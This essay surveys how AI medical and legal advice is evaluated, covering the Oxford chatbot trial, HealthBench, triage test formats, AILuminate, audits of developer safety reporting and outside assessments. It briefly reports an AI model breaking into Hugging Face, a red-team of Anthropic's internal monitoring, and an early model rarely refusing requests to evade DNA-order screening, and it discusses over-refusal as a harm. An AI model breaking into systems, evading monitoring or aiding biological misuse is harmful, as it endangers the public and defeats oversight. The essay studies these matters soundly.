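A developer deciding how much to test medical advice needs to know how often the advice goes wrong, which depends heavily on who asks the questions. Testers can give a model a written patient case and grade its reply. They can also give the case to a member of the public, let that person talk to the model, and grade what the person decides to do. In a study led by the University of Oxford, Andrew Bean and colleagues did both with the same ten cases and got very different results.

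### What happened when people used the chatbots

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which nearly 1,300 online participants had to work out what condition a patient probably had and what to do next, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. Doctors helped to write the cases, which ranged from a common cold to a bleed on the brain, according to Reuters (2026). Some participants used a chatbot, while a control group used any other method they liked, which for most was a search engine.

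Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes a test of chatbots that ran on GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. When the researchers gave the full cases directly to these models, the models identified the condition 95% of the time and recommended the right action just over 56% of the time. People who used the same models identified the condition less than 35% of the time and chose the right action about 44% of the time. People who used search engines identified the condition more than 40% of the time, a small but statistically significant advantage over the chatbot users. The chatbot users chose the right action no more often than the control group did.

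Participants often didn't know which details the chatbot needed, and they tended to give them a few at a time. The replies mixed good and bad advice, which participants struggled to tell apart, and some participants ignored a correct diagnosis. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two participants described the same brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o, mentioning a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever" and got advice to seek medical help immediately. The other called it a "terrible headache" and got a reply suggesting that it might be a migraine and advising rest in a dark room, which could have killed a real patient. Weidinger and colleagues had invented a very similar exchange in 2021 to illustrate the risk.

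Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, told Science News that the models' medical knowledge would be hard to improve and that the problem was their interaction with people. His explanation fits the results for identifying the condition well, since accuracy fell by about 60 percentage points once people were involved. It fits the results for choosing an action less well. The models chose wrongly more than 40% of the time even when given the full case, and involving people lowered accuracy by only about another 12 points. The choice of action usually matters more for safety, since a patient who goes to hospital with the wrong idea of their illness can still get the right treatment.

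The participants were not ill and worked from a written case, so frightened patients might describe their condition better or worse than they did. The three models were among the best available in late 2024, and their scores don't measure how well current models perform.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI's HealthBench tests the model alone. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of research, reports that OpenAI developed the benchmark's 5,000 health conversations with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The tested model writes the next reply in a conversation, and another model grades the reply against a rubric, a list of criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a reply either meets it or doesn't. The score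 is the total points divided by the highest possible total.

Here is an example with an invented medicine and rubric. A father writes that his daughter weighs 12 kg, has a fever and has had three spoonfuls of cold syrup today. He asks how much of a fever medicine he can give her. The label allows 15 mg per kilogram in one dose, which is 180 mg for her, and four doses a day, for a daily total of 720 mg. But each spoonful of syrup contained 200 mg of the same drug. She has already had 600 mg, so she can have only 120 mg more today.

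The rubric gives 10 points for noticing that both products contain the same drug, 8 for stating the single-dose limit for her weight, and 6 for explaining how to measure a dose. It takes away 9 for recommending an amount that would put her over the daily limit.

| Reply | Points out of 24 | Score | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends 180 mg as the limit for one dose, explains how to measure it, and suggests checking with a pharmacist | 8 + 6 − 9 = 5 | 21% | Harm: she gets 780 mg in a day |
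| Declines to discuss doses and tells him to see a doctor | 0 | 0% | Over-refusal |
| Notices the shared drug, states the single-dose limit, allows 120 mg more today and explains how to measure it | 10 + 8 + 6 = 24 | 100% | None |

The dangerous reply scores higher than the refusal, so a model's average could rise while its dangerous replies became more common. The refusal could also hurt the child, because a father who gets no help in the middle of the night may read the label, forget about the syrup and give her 180 mg anyway. A developer therefore has to look at separate counts of harmful answers and over-refusals as well as the average.

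### The 2026 scores

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for several versions of HealthBench. HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 difficult conversations, HealthBench Consensus uses criteria that physicians agreed on, and HealthBench Professional covers questions from clinicians.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
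| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

OpenAI adjusts these scores for length because a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. On HealthBench Professional, it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's replies averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7.

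OpenAI believes that the original HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models, meaning that further differences in score are weak evidence of which model is better. Disagreements between physicians may contribute to this noise. In 94% of the cases that *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* analyses, exactly two physicians judged whether a reply met a criterion, so there was no third physician to break a tie.

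In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) built a Chinese benchmark with 30 criteria for each case and asked physicians to answer 285 of the cases. Other physicians graded these answers and found that they met about 10 of the 30 criteria on average. A sensible doctor probably leaves out much of what a rubric rewards, so a HealthBench score of 58 does not mean that 42% of the replies are unsafe.

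*InclusionMed* (November 2026), an assessment of medical benchmarks and 22 recent models, dropped the original HealthBench because eight models of very different strength had similar scores on it, but kept HealthBench Professional. On that benchmark, the ten models that ranked highest overall did best on communicating with patients, with a median score of 69.1. Their median was 48.8 on safety and ethics and 47.0 on medical calculation, the skill the father needs, although at most 34 questions tested calculation.

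Seven of the ten models did worst on criteria about gathering information and asking for clarification. The 2025 survey had already described this behaviour as unreliable, and missing information was one of the main problems in the Oxford trial. Current models may therefore still fail to ask for information they need, but this evidence is indirect because the questions came from clinicians, who know what to mention.

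The InclusionMed team narrowed 388 candidate benchmarks to five, none of them intended mainly to test how well models help patients and the public. The best recent scores therefore measure how well models help professionals, and only roughly indicate how well the same models would help the father.

### One emergency, two formats

Triage means deciding how soon someone needs care. A chatbot under-triages if it tells a person in danger to wait, and over-triages if it sends someone with a minor problem to hospital. Over-triage adds to crowding in emergency departments, which delays care for everyone. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that the chatbots were good at recognising psychiatric emergencies but tended to over-triage other cases.

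*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of clear emergencies and over-triaged 64.8% of cases that people could manage at home.

The first figure received a lot of public attention. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) investigated how much of that figure came from the test itself. The figure was based on four cases, each in 16 versions, and ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of the 64 versions. The model was instructed to answer with one of four letters, use only the information in the message and ask no questions.

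In their first experiment, the researchers gave five models a description of an asthma attack 25 times in each of two formats. When the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care four times, Gemini 3 Flash six times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. When they could answer in their own words, all three recommended emergency care every time. The two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

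This suggests that letters make models look more dangerous than they are, but a second experiment suggested the opposite. Six models answered the original study's cases. On the four emergencies, they under-triaged 17% of the time in the original format, always on the same asthma case. When they answered patient-style versions of the cases in their own words, the figure rose to 50%.

Much of that increase came from the scale. Its most urgent option was to go to an emergency department now, and the next was to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Every free-text answer counted as under-triage recommended same-day care, which the graders placed in the less urgent group. Many answers also told the patient to seek more urgent help depending on something they should check or report, and a test of a single reply can't show what would happen next.

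Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health and used only one version of each case, so they did not show that the original result was wrong for that product. Same-day care can also be too slow for someone who is struggling to breathe. But a developer could have reported a failure rate of either 17% or 50% for the same models on the same four emergencies, and would probably have given triage a different priority depending on which figure it used.

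### AILuminate, and what it leaves out about law

A developer can get a reassuring result on legal advice without checking whether the advice is correct. AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the consortium chose the hazards for an early version. The consortium reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies, interviewed 12 experts from civil society, and gave priority to hazards that met at least one of three criteria: the harm is widely recognised as illegal, poses a heightened risk to society, or poses a heightened risk to individuals.

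This produced 13 categories, including specialised advice, which presumably qualified because of the risk to individuals. The early version tested only seven, mostly crimes, weapons, self-harm and hate. It didn't test specialised advice, and it left out over-refusal because the team lacked the resources to assess it.

Version 1.0 did test specialised advice. According to *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), the category now covers health, law, money and elections, and has 1,000 confidential prompts, as many as indiscriminate weapons. If the prompts were split evenly among the four topics, 250 would be about law. The prompts imitate malicious or vulnerable users, so they leave out most people with an ordinary legal problem. The benchmark also treats the category as a "contextual" hazard, so organisations can omit it where it isn't relevant to their product.

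A reply passes if it refuses to give advice or includes a disclaimer, such as a suggestion to consult a professional. Graders are told not to judge accuracy. If a tenant has five days to respond to an eviction notice, a reply that gives the deadline as thirty days and recommends a lawyer would pass, while one that gives the correct deadline without a disclaimer would fail. In the medicine example, the reply with the overdose would pass because it mentions a pharmacist, the refusal would also pass, and the only correct answer would fail.

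The rule is practical because automated graders can spot a disclaimer in an answer about any country's law, whereas checking whether the answer is accurate takes lawyers who know that law. A disclaimer may also persuade some people to get a second opinion. But the AILuminate score in this category does not measure how often a model gets the law wrong, so a developer that used it to decide whether legal advice needed more work would be relying on the wrong evidence. Ghosh and colleagues note that they did not design the hazard categories to assess the risk of actual harm.

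The rule also conflicts with other tests. Astra adds fewer excessive caveats and refuses fewer harmless requests than earlier models, which OpenAI counts as an improvement. Training a model to do well on AILuminate might make it worse by OpenAI's measure.

A more useful legal test could borrow from the medical ones. Lawyers would write cases for particular places and dates, and leave out facts that tenants often forget, such as when the notice arrived. They would check whether the model asks for the missing facts, gets the deadline right, and cites laws and court decisions that exist. They would separately count refusals to explain the notice, which could leave a tenant who can't afford a lawyer with no help. The testers could then give the same cases to members of the public, some with a chatbot and some with a search engine, and see how many in each group would have responded in time.

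### What Anthropic looks for in a wellbeing evaluation

Most of Anthropic's guidance on wellbeing evaluations applies equally well to medical and legal tests. The main requirements are:

- Define exactly what counts as a pass or a failure, with evidence for why it matters.
- Include mild and severe cases, and report them separately.
- Score different qualities separately instead of combining them in one judgement.
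- Test the product that people use. A test through a developer interface is poor evidence about a consumer chatbot.
- Use realistic conversations, including long ones in which the risk grows.
- Use at least 1,000 different items for simple tests with single replies, or about 100 for complex conversations.
- Compare AI graders with human experts, and consider using a grader other than the models under test.

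By these standards, every test described here has weaknesses. HealthBench has plenty of conversations, but its overall score combines many qualities. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the actual consumer product, but based their figure for emergencies on only four cases. The Oxford trial had real people and a control group, but only ten cases.

Anthropic also warns against using a model to grade related models. *InclusionMed* used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to grade HealthBench Professional, and among the ten leading models, OpenAI's two ranked first and second in all six named medical specialties. Those two may be the best, but also grading the answers with another company's model would make the result more convincing.

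Developers can partly replace human participants with simulated users, models that play the part of a person. OpenAI uses them in tests on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The simulated user reacts to what the tested model says, and OpenAI checks every reply, so the test can reveal problems that develop over a long exchange. Anthropic calls simulated users "useful but imperfect" and wants researchers to compare them with real use. For example, if a simulated father always mentions the cold syrup, the test would never show whether the model asks about other medicines.

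### How the method changes the order of risks

Suppose a developer ranks subjects by how often its model fails. In the Oxford figures for models alone, the failure rate for identifying medical conditions is 5%, so the developer would rank medicine below a subject with a 20% failure rate. In the figures for people using chatbots, the rate is more than 65%, so it would rank medicine above that subject. The second figure is closer to what happens when a patient asks for help, though neither measures how often people are injured.

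Some tests of the model alone provide even less basis for ranking risks. In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, researchers graded 110 answers that five public chatbots gave in May 2026 to patients' questions about blood vessels and surgery. All but three got the highest mark for agreement with medical guidelines, and none was rated high risk. Because the scores were bunched at one end of each scale, the researchers warned that the results did not establish that the answers were safe for patients to rely on. They also found the answers hard to read.

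The Oxford trial is also relevant to OpenAI's "net new" criterion, because it compared chatbots with the sources people would otherwise use. Chatbot users identified conditions slightly less often than people with search engines. But they were not clearly worse at choosing what to do, only no better, and the models are now old. The trial therefore gives a developer a good reason to repeat the comparison with a current model, but it doesn't settle whether medical advice would meet the criterion.

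Such trials take too long to repeat for every release. Bean and colleagues tested models from late 2024 and published their results in February 2026, by which time developers had released several newer generations. A developer could instead run one trial on a subject where many people ask for advice and mistakes are serious, and also give the same cases to simulated users and directly to the model. If simulated patients who forget to mention important details predicted the participants' mistakes, and complete written cases did not, the developer would know to use simulated patients as the quicker test for its next model.

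## Audits of published evaluations: where the effort went

HealthBench and the Oxford trial show how researchers can test medical advice, but not how much effort developers put into testing it compared with other risks. Companies rarely reveal what they spend on each harm category, so outsiders count what the companies publish and compare it with their stated priorities. The audit of the White House pledge did this for one set of promises. Other researchers have counted evaluations of social impacts, the subjects of companies' research papers, and the severe risks covered in system cards.

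### What developers report about social impacts

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. It looked for seven subjects, which did not include medical or legal advice: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

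Annotators scored each report from 0 to 3 on each subject. A report got 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague statement such as "we check for bias", 2 for a result on a named benchmark, and 3 for a result with enough detail for readers to understand it in context. Two annotators independently scored a subset of 390 items, and a lead author settled their disagreements.

Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average, compared with 2.64 for outside evaluations. Only 8% of developers' reports covered working conditions. The table gives average scores for three companies, and each average covers both old and recent releases.

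| Subject | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 1.22 | 2.00 | 1.47 |
| Sensitive content | 1.33 | 2.00 | 1.29 |
| Unequal performance | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| Environmental costs | 0.00 | 1.13 | 0.29 |
| Privacy | 0.11 | 1.27 | 0.47 |
| Financial costs | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Working conditions | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

The gap between developers and outsiders results partly from the method. The team found outside papers by searching for evaluations of each subject, so nearly all of those papers contained one. A developer's report got a zero for every subject it left out. The scores measure how fully a developer described a test, so a poor test with a thorough description could get a 3.

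Reuel and colleagues also found that developers reported less over time, especially on environmental costs and bias. The average for environmental costs clearly fell, from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. The decline is less clear for bias, where the average rose from 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the third, the highest since early 2023. Each quarter since 2022 has included between one and 22 models, so the averages depend heavily on which companies released models that quarter. Following individual companies gives better evidence. Meta, for example, described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its latest release in the sample.

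The team also interviewed ten people who worked for developers or had been closely involved in building or evaluating models. One said bias was "not a priority right now" and companies played it down because of the political climate. The same person said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies report nothing about the environment because they don't want to look bad. Sensitive content gets a lot of testing because an offensive answer can embarrass a company and its business customers.

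At some companies, commercial and political considerations apparently help decide what counts as urgent. Ten anonymous interviews can't show how common these motives are, but they help explain "internal governance priorities", the vaguest guide Google DeepMind gives to its priorities.

The study cannot show whether developers neglect social impacts in favour of catastrophic risks. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out reports on subjects such as biosecurity, so they had no figure for severe risks to compare with the 0.77.

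### What company researchers write about

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. A language model read the titles and abstracts and classified 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research. If half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper.

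The team then searched titles and abstracts for keywords on high-risk uses and problems, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and false statements by models. After the adjustment for authorship, 67 company papers matched, about 4% of the companies' output, compared with 217 university papers, or 6%. Companies published nine papers on medical subjects and six on behavioural risks such as persuasion and sycophancy. None of the behavioural-risk papers, from companies or universities, dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with chatbots.

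The 4% is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, including many unrelated to safety, so it makes the neglect look worse than it is. About 16% of company papers, or roughly 240, were safety research. The 67 high-risk papers equal more than a quarter of that number, although many of them did not count as safety papers. Companies and universities also differed little, which weakens the argument that commercial motives explain the neglect, since universities don't sell chatbots. Strauss and colleagues attribute this similarity to a philosophy centred on existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term future, which they think shaped research at the companies and later spread to universities.

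Keyword searches miss papers that use other words. The medical keywords included "hospital" and "clinician", for example, so the search could miss a paper about patients who misread a chatbot's advice. No group of keywords covered legal advice to the public. More importantly, the team excluded the system cards of Anthropic and OpenAI, where both companies publish many of their safety tests. A company could test medical answers for every release, report the results in its system cards and still appear to have done no medical testing.

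The study is therefore better evidence about what companies share as research than about what they test. It found that this research increasingly focused on alignment (getting models to behave as intended) and testing models before release, while bias received less attention.

### Which severe risks the system cards cover

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on their safety practices. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, particularly from AI. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator.

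Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) focused on these grades and on the safety commitments that companies had weakened. All three companies got a C+ for risk assessment, but one expert on the panel objected that they defined dangerous capabilities too narrowly, with "no discussion of how risks are chosen". The same expert called the usual focus "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)".

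OpenAI published its five criteria in 2025, so "no discussion" is too strong if it includes company policies. But the complaint about narrowness also applies to the Index, whose risk assessment domain gives priority to weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself, and misalignment or deception. Even excellent testing of medical advice would earn a company no credit in that domain. A separate domain, Current Harms, relies largely on benchmarks run by outsiders, which measure how a model behaves rather than how much work its developer did. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that these benchmarks probably understate the harm.

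The institute also had to take companies' statements as true, and it admits that it often cannot tell poor safety work from poor disclosure.

The Index's notes on what each company tested are its most useful evidence for comparing priorities. The table summarises the notes for the flagship models the Index assessed from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
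|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Not listed | Not listed | Tested |
| Cyberattacks | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Automating AI research | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Scheming and misalignment | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Manipulation | Tested in two simulated campaigns | Not mentioned | Tested, including on human participants |
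| Controlled trial of how much the model helps an attacker | None | None | None |

All three companies tested the subjects on which their policies largely agree. The gap in persuasion testing for GPT-5.5 also matches OpenAI's stated priorities, because the company had dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework a year earlier. Anthropic tested manipulation even though its own framework required no decision on it. Anthropic's testers tried to get the model to run two campaigns, one to suppress voting and one to divide the public, and found it still needed a lot of human direction. In Google's experiment, the model changed people's beliefs more than a comparison without AI did, but not by enough to trigger the company's alert.

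The row on radiological and nuclear weapons is less reliable than the others. The institute's heading was "Biosecurity & Chemical Risk", so its staff may not have looked for nuclear tests at the other two companies.

None of the three companies ran a human uplift trial on these models. In such a trial, researchers give some participants the model and others only ordinary tools such as the internet, then compare how far each group gets with a dangerous task. The trials are slow and expensive, but they come closest to measuring what a model adds. Anthropic had run two for Claude Opus 4.6, the previous version, and an outside laboratory had included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in another, so some evidence from such trials existed, but it came from older models.

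Newer system cards have kept the emphasis on severe risks. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) put the assessment of the company's three Tracked Categories near the front, whereas the September card for GPT-6 Astra put it in the tenth chapter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 puts its Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations first in its list of tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives biology and cybersecurity as examples of fields where the public version has extra safeguards. Google's October report on Gemini 4 Argon still covers manipulation.

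The OpenAI cards also cover everyday harms. The Astra card has sections on users under 18, health, mental health and false statements, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published a month later, added a test called MentalHealthBench. But no heading in the first nine chapters of the Astra card mentions bias, legal advice or persuasion. The general tests with difficult prompts may cover some of these, but a reader could not tell from the headings where to find, for example, how often Astra gets an eviction deadline wrong.

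### Why page counts mislead

In OpenAI's Astra card, the chapter on health is about two pages long, and the chapter on monitorability (whether people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to catch bad behaviour) is about 28. These page counts don't show how much work went into each area. OpenAI's health benchmark, HealthBench, took a lot of work to build, but the company can now run it on each new model and print a table. A new kind of test needs pages of explanation even if two people built it in a month.

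Developers include some pages of system cards for legal protection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thinks they include a lot of material "in case something goes wrong". He skipped much of it because the results were unsurprising.

Publishing rules also distort the counts. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, but not of their tests for bias or medical advice. A company that did equal work on both would still tend to publish more about catastrophic risks, although secrecy about weapons tests counteracts this.

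Counting tests, like counting pages, can misrepresent how much effort went into an evaluation. A set of a thousand automated chemistry questions counts as one test, and so does a laboratory trial with a hundred volunteers, though the trial might cost a hundred times as much. Companies also split their results among several documents. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google referred readers to its earlier report on Gemini 3 Pro for details, so anyone who counted only the tests in the newer model card would have missed much of the testing.

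Staff hours, computing power and money for each harm category would measure effort much better than published tests do. OpenAI's figure for the computing power it uses on monitoring is a rare example. Without more such figures, readers can tell from a published test that a company did some work on a subject, but they can conclude very little when no test is published.

### Should rare catastrophes or present harms come first?

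The Future of Life Institute argues that companies must deliberately test for rare and severe harms because market forces, which often suffice for routine risks, won't make them. A customer who gets bad answers can switch to another chatbot, and one who gets hurt can sue. But no customer can tell which of two chatbots makes an epidemic more likely, and after an epidemic it is too late to switch. The institute also cites a 2024 paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers to support its view that planning for existential risks is urgent.

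The argument is stronger when the harm is irreversible, a factor included in OpenAI's criteria, because a developer can't wait for the first complaints and then correct its mistake.

Strauss and colleagues, by contrast, object to prioritizing "speculative future dangers" over harms already happening, and point to lawsuits over companion chatbots, invented legal citations and copyright. They trace the focus on rare catastrophes partly to ideas such as Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs everything else.

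The best argument in these audits is that companies have a conflict of interest when they choose which risks to evaluate. When companies disclose risks, they concentrate on malicious users and say little about harm from their own profit-seeking. AI companies don't earn money from bioweapons, so they have little commercial reason to avoid looking for that danger. But evidence that lonely people can't stop using a company's chatbot would threaten its revenue. If this argument is right, companies will tend to neglect harms from what they sell, whatever their official criteria.

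The interviews by Reuel and colleagues suggest that market forces work for offensive content, which companies test intensively to protect their reputations. Market forces work badly for bias, which at least one developer played down when the political climate changed. They can even make a problem worse, since users in OpenAI's trial liked the flattering version of GPT-4o. They are also weak when people don't notice the harm. The institute's argument therefore justifies deliberate testing for many everyday harms as well as for catastrophes.

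But the word "speculative" is harder to justify now than in May 2025, when Strauss and colleagues published their paper. By the following summer, Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. The comparison with Pascal's wager also fails if the probabilities are not tiny. The experts in the Delphi study put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at about one in five over five years, and even a tenth of that would be too high to ignore.

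One expert on the Index's panel named psychosis, suicide and cybersecurity as the largest risks that have already materialised. That list doesn't divide neatly into present harms and possible catastrophes, because hacking is both. The dispute is sharpest over risks such as engineered epidemics, which nobody has seen happen, and bias, where no single case is a disaster. Perfect data on companies' spending would not settle how to divide effort between those two, but it would show whether a company had spent almost nothing on one of them, which the published counts can't show.

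### Who chooses what outsiders examine

A company that invites outsiders to test its model usually decides which risks they look at and when. SecureBio, a group that studies biological risks, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

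SecureBio found that an early version of the model rarely refused requests to help evade the screening of DNA orders when OpenAI had switched off the separate filters around it. In response, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. The model had already refused these requests with all safeguards on, so the change added a second layer of protection.

SecureBio had 15 working days from first access to final report. The EU Code's drafters consider 20 working days appropriate for evaluating most systemic risks, although OpenAI's own testing may have taken longer than SecureBio's. Good work by biologists on biological risks can't show whether OpenAI should also have invited experts on persuasion or tenancy law.

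In September 2026, OpenAI published a list of four areas that it wants outside assessors to examine. *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with external safety experts, wrote the document. One area is OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments about risk. Assessors would check whether the evidence supports the argument, whether staff followed the conditions they had set, and whether training rewards deception or getting around restrictions. They would examine models in training and internal use as well as finished products.

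Assessors would also check whether the safeguards around a model withstand jailbreaks and stop it from giving attackers more help with hacking or biology. OpenAI also wants authorised tests under realistic conditions, including tests of how AI agents behave when they meet access controls and sandboxes.

A safety case has to state its assumptions and the risk that remains, which gives outsiders specific claims to challenge. But its author chooses which risks it covers. An assessor could confirm every claim in a safety case about cyberattacks without asking why there was none about medical advice. OpenAI does say that assessors should be able to "identify risks we may have missed", but whether they can do so depends on what access they get and who pays for the work. The document also lists seven principles for assessments, under which developers would get time to fix problems before publication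 and could ask for redactions. Time for fixes is sensible when a finding would help attackers, but a company could also use these rules to delay or soften an embarrassing report.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a proposal from the same month, would give outsiders much deeper access. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, suggest that independent evaluators work inside a company's offices with access similar to that of its own staff. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. The proposal asks companies to open at least three areas to evaluators:

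- monitoring of the AI agents that the company uses internally
- security controls and permissions for those agents
- alignment of models throughout their development and use

Two pilot assessments came before the proposal. In March 2026, one person from the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host such assessments, and Anthropic's chief executive promised a permanent arrangement.

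The evaluators' independence would depend on details such as whether the company chose when to invite them or they could arrive unannounced. Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Evaluators would get any additional information they asked for unless the company gave a specific reason to refuse. The company could redact sensitive details but not findings that merely made it look bad, and the evaluators would state whether redactions affected their conclusions. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board or a similar body, and eventually to a government if that failed.

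These rules would make it much harder for a company to steer an investigation once it had begun. The three areas are still narrow, since all concern risks from a company's own use of AI. Charnock and colleagues chose them partly because evaluators can assess them soon and need access inside the company to do it properly. They want later assessments to cover a wider range and look for risks nobody has listed. Reuel is a co-author, so people can support this kind of work without thinking social impacts matter less.

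The Future of Life Institute's panel similarly criticised the fact that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay outside testers, which limits the testers' independence, and other companies say little about whether testers may publish freely. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use".

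Unlike most governments, Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the state's law on catastrophic risks. The audit could catch a company that skipped a test it had promised, but the law gives the auditor little reason to ask about everyday harms.

Outsiders can test for many everyday harms without a developer's permission. Anyone with an ordinary account can ask a chatbot about a child's fever or an eviction notice, as the Youth AI Safety Institute did with its teenage accounts. But outsiders can't see how often real users ask such questions or what answers they get. Strauss and colleagues propose tiered access to these records. Approved academics would get limited samples with privacy protections, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand what they needed. Researchers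 could then choose their own subjects, including some that a company would prefer not to have studied.
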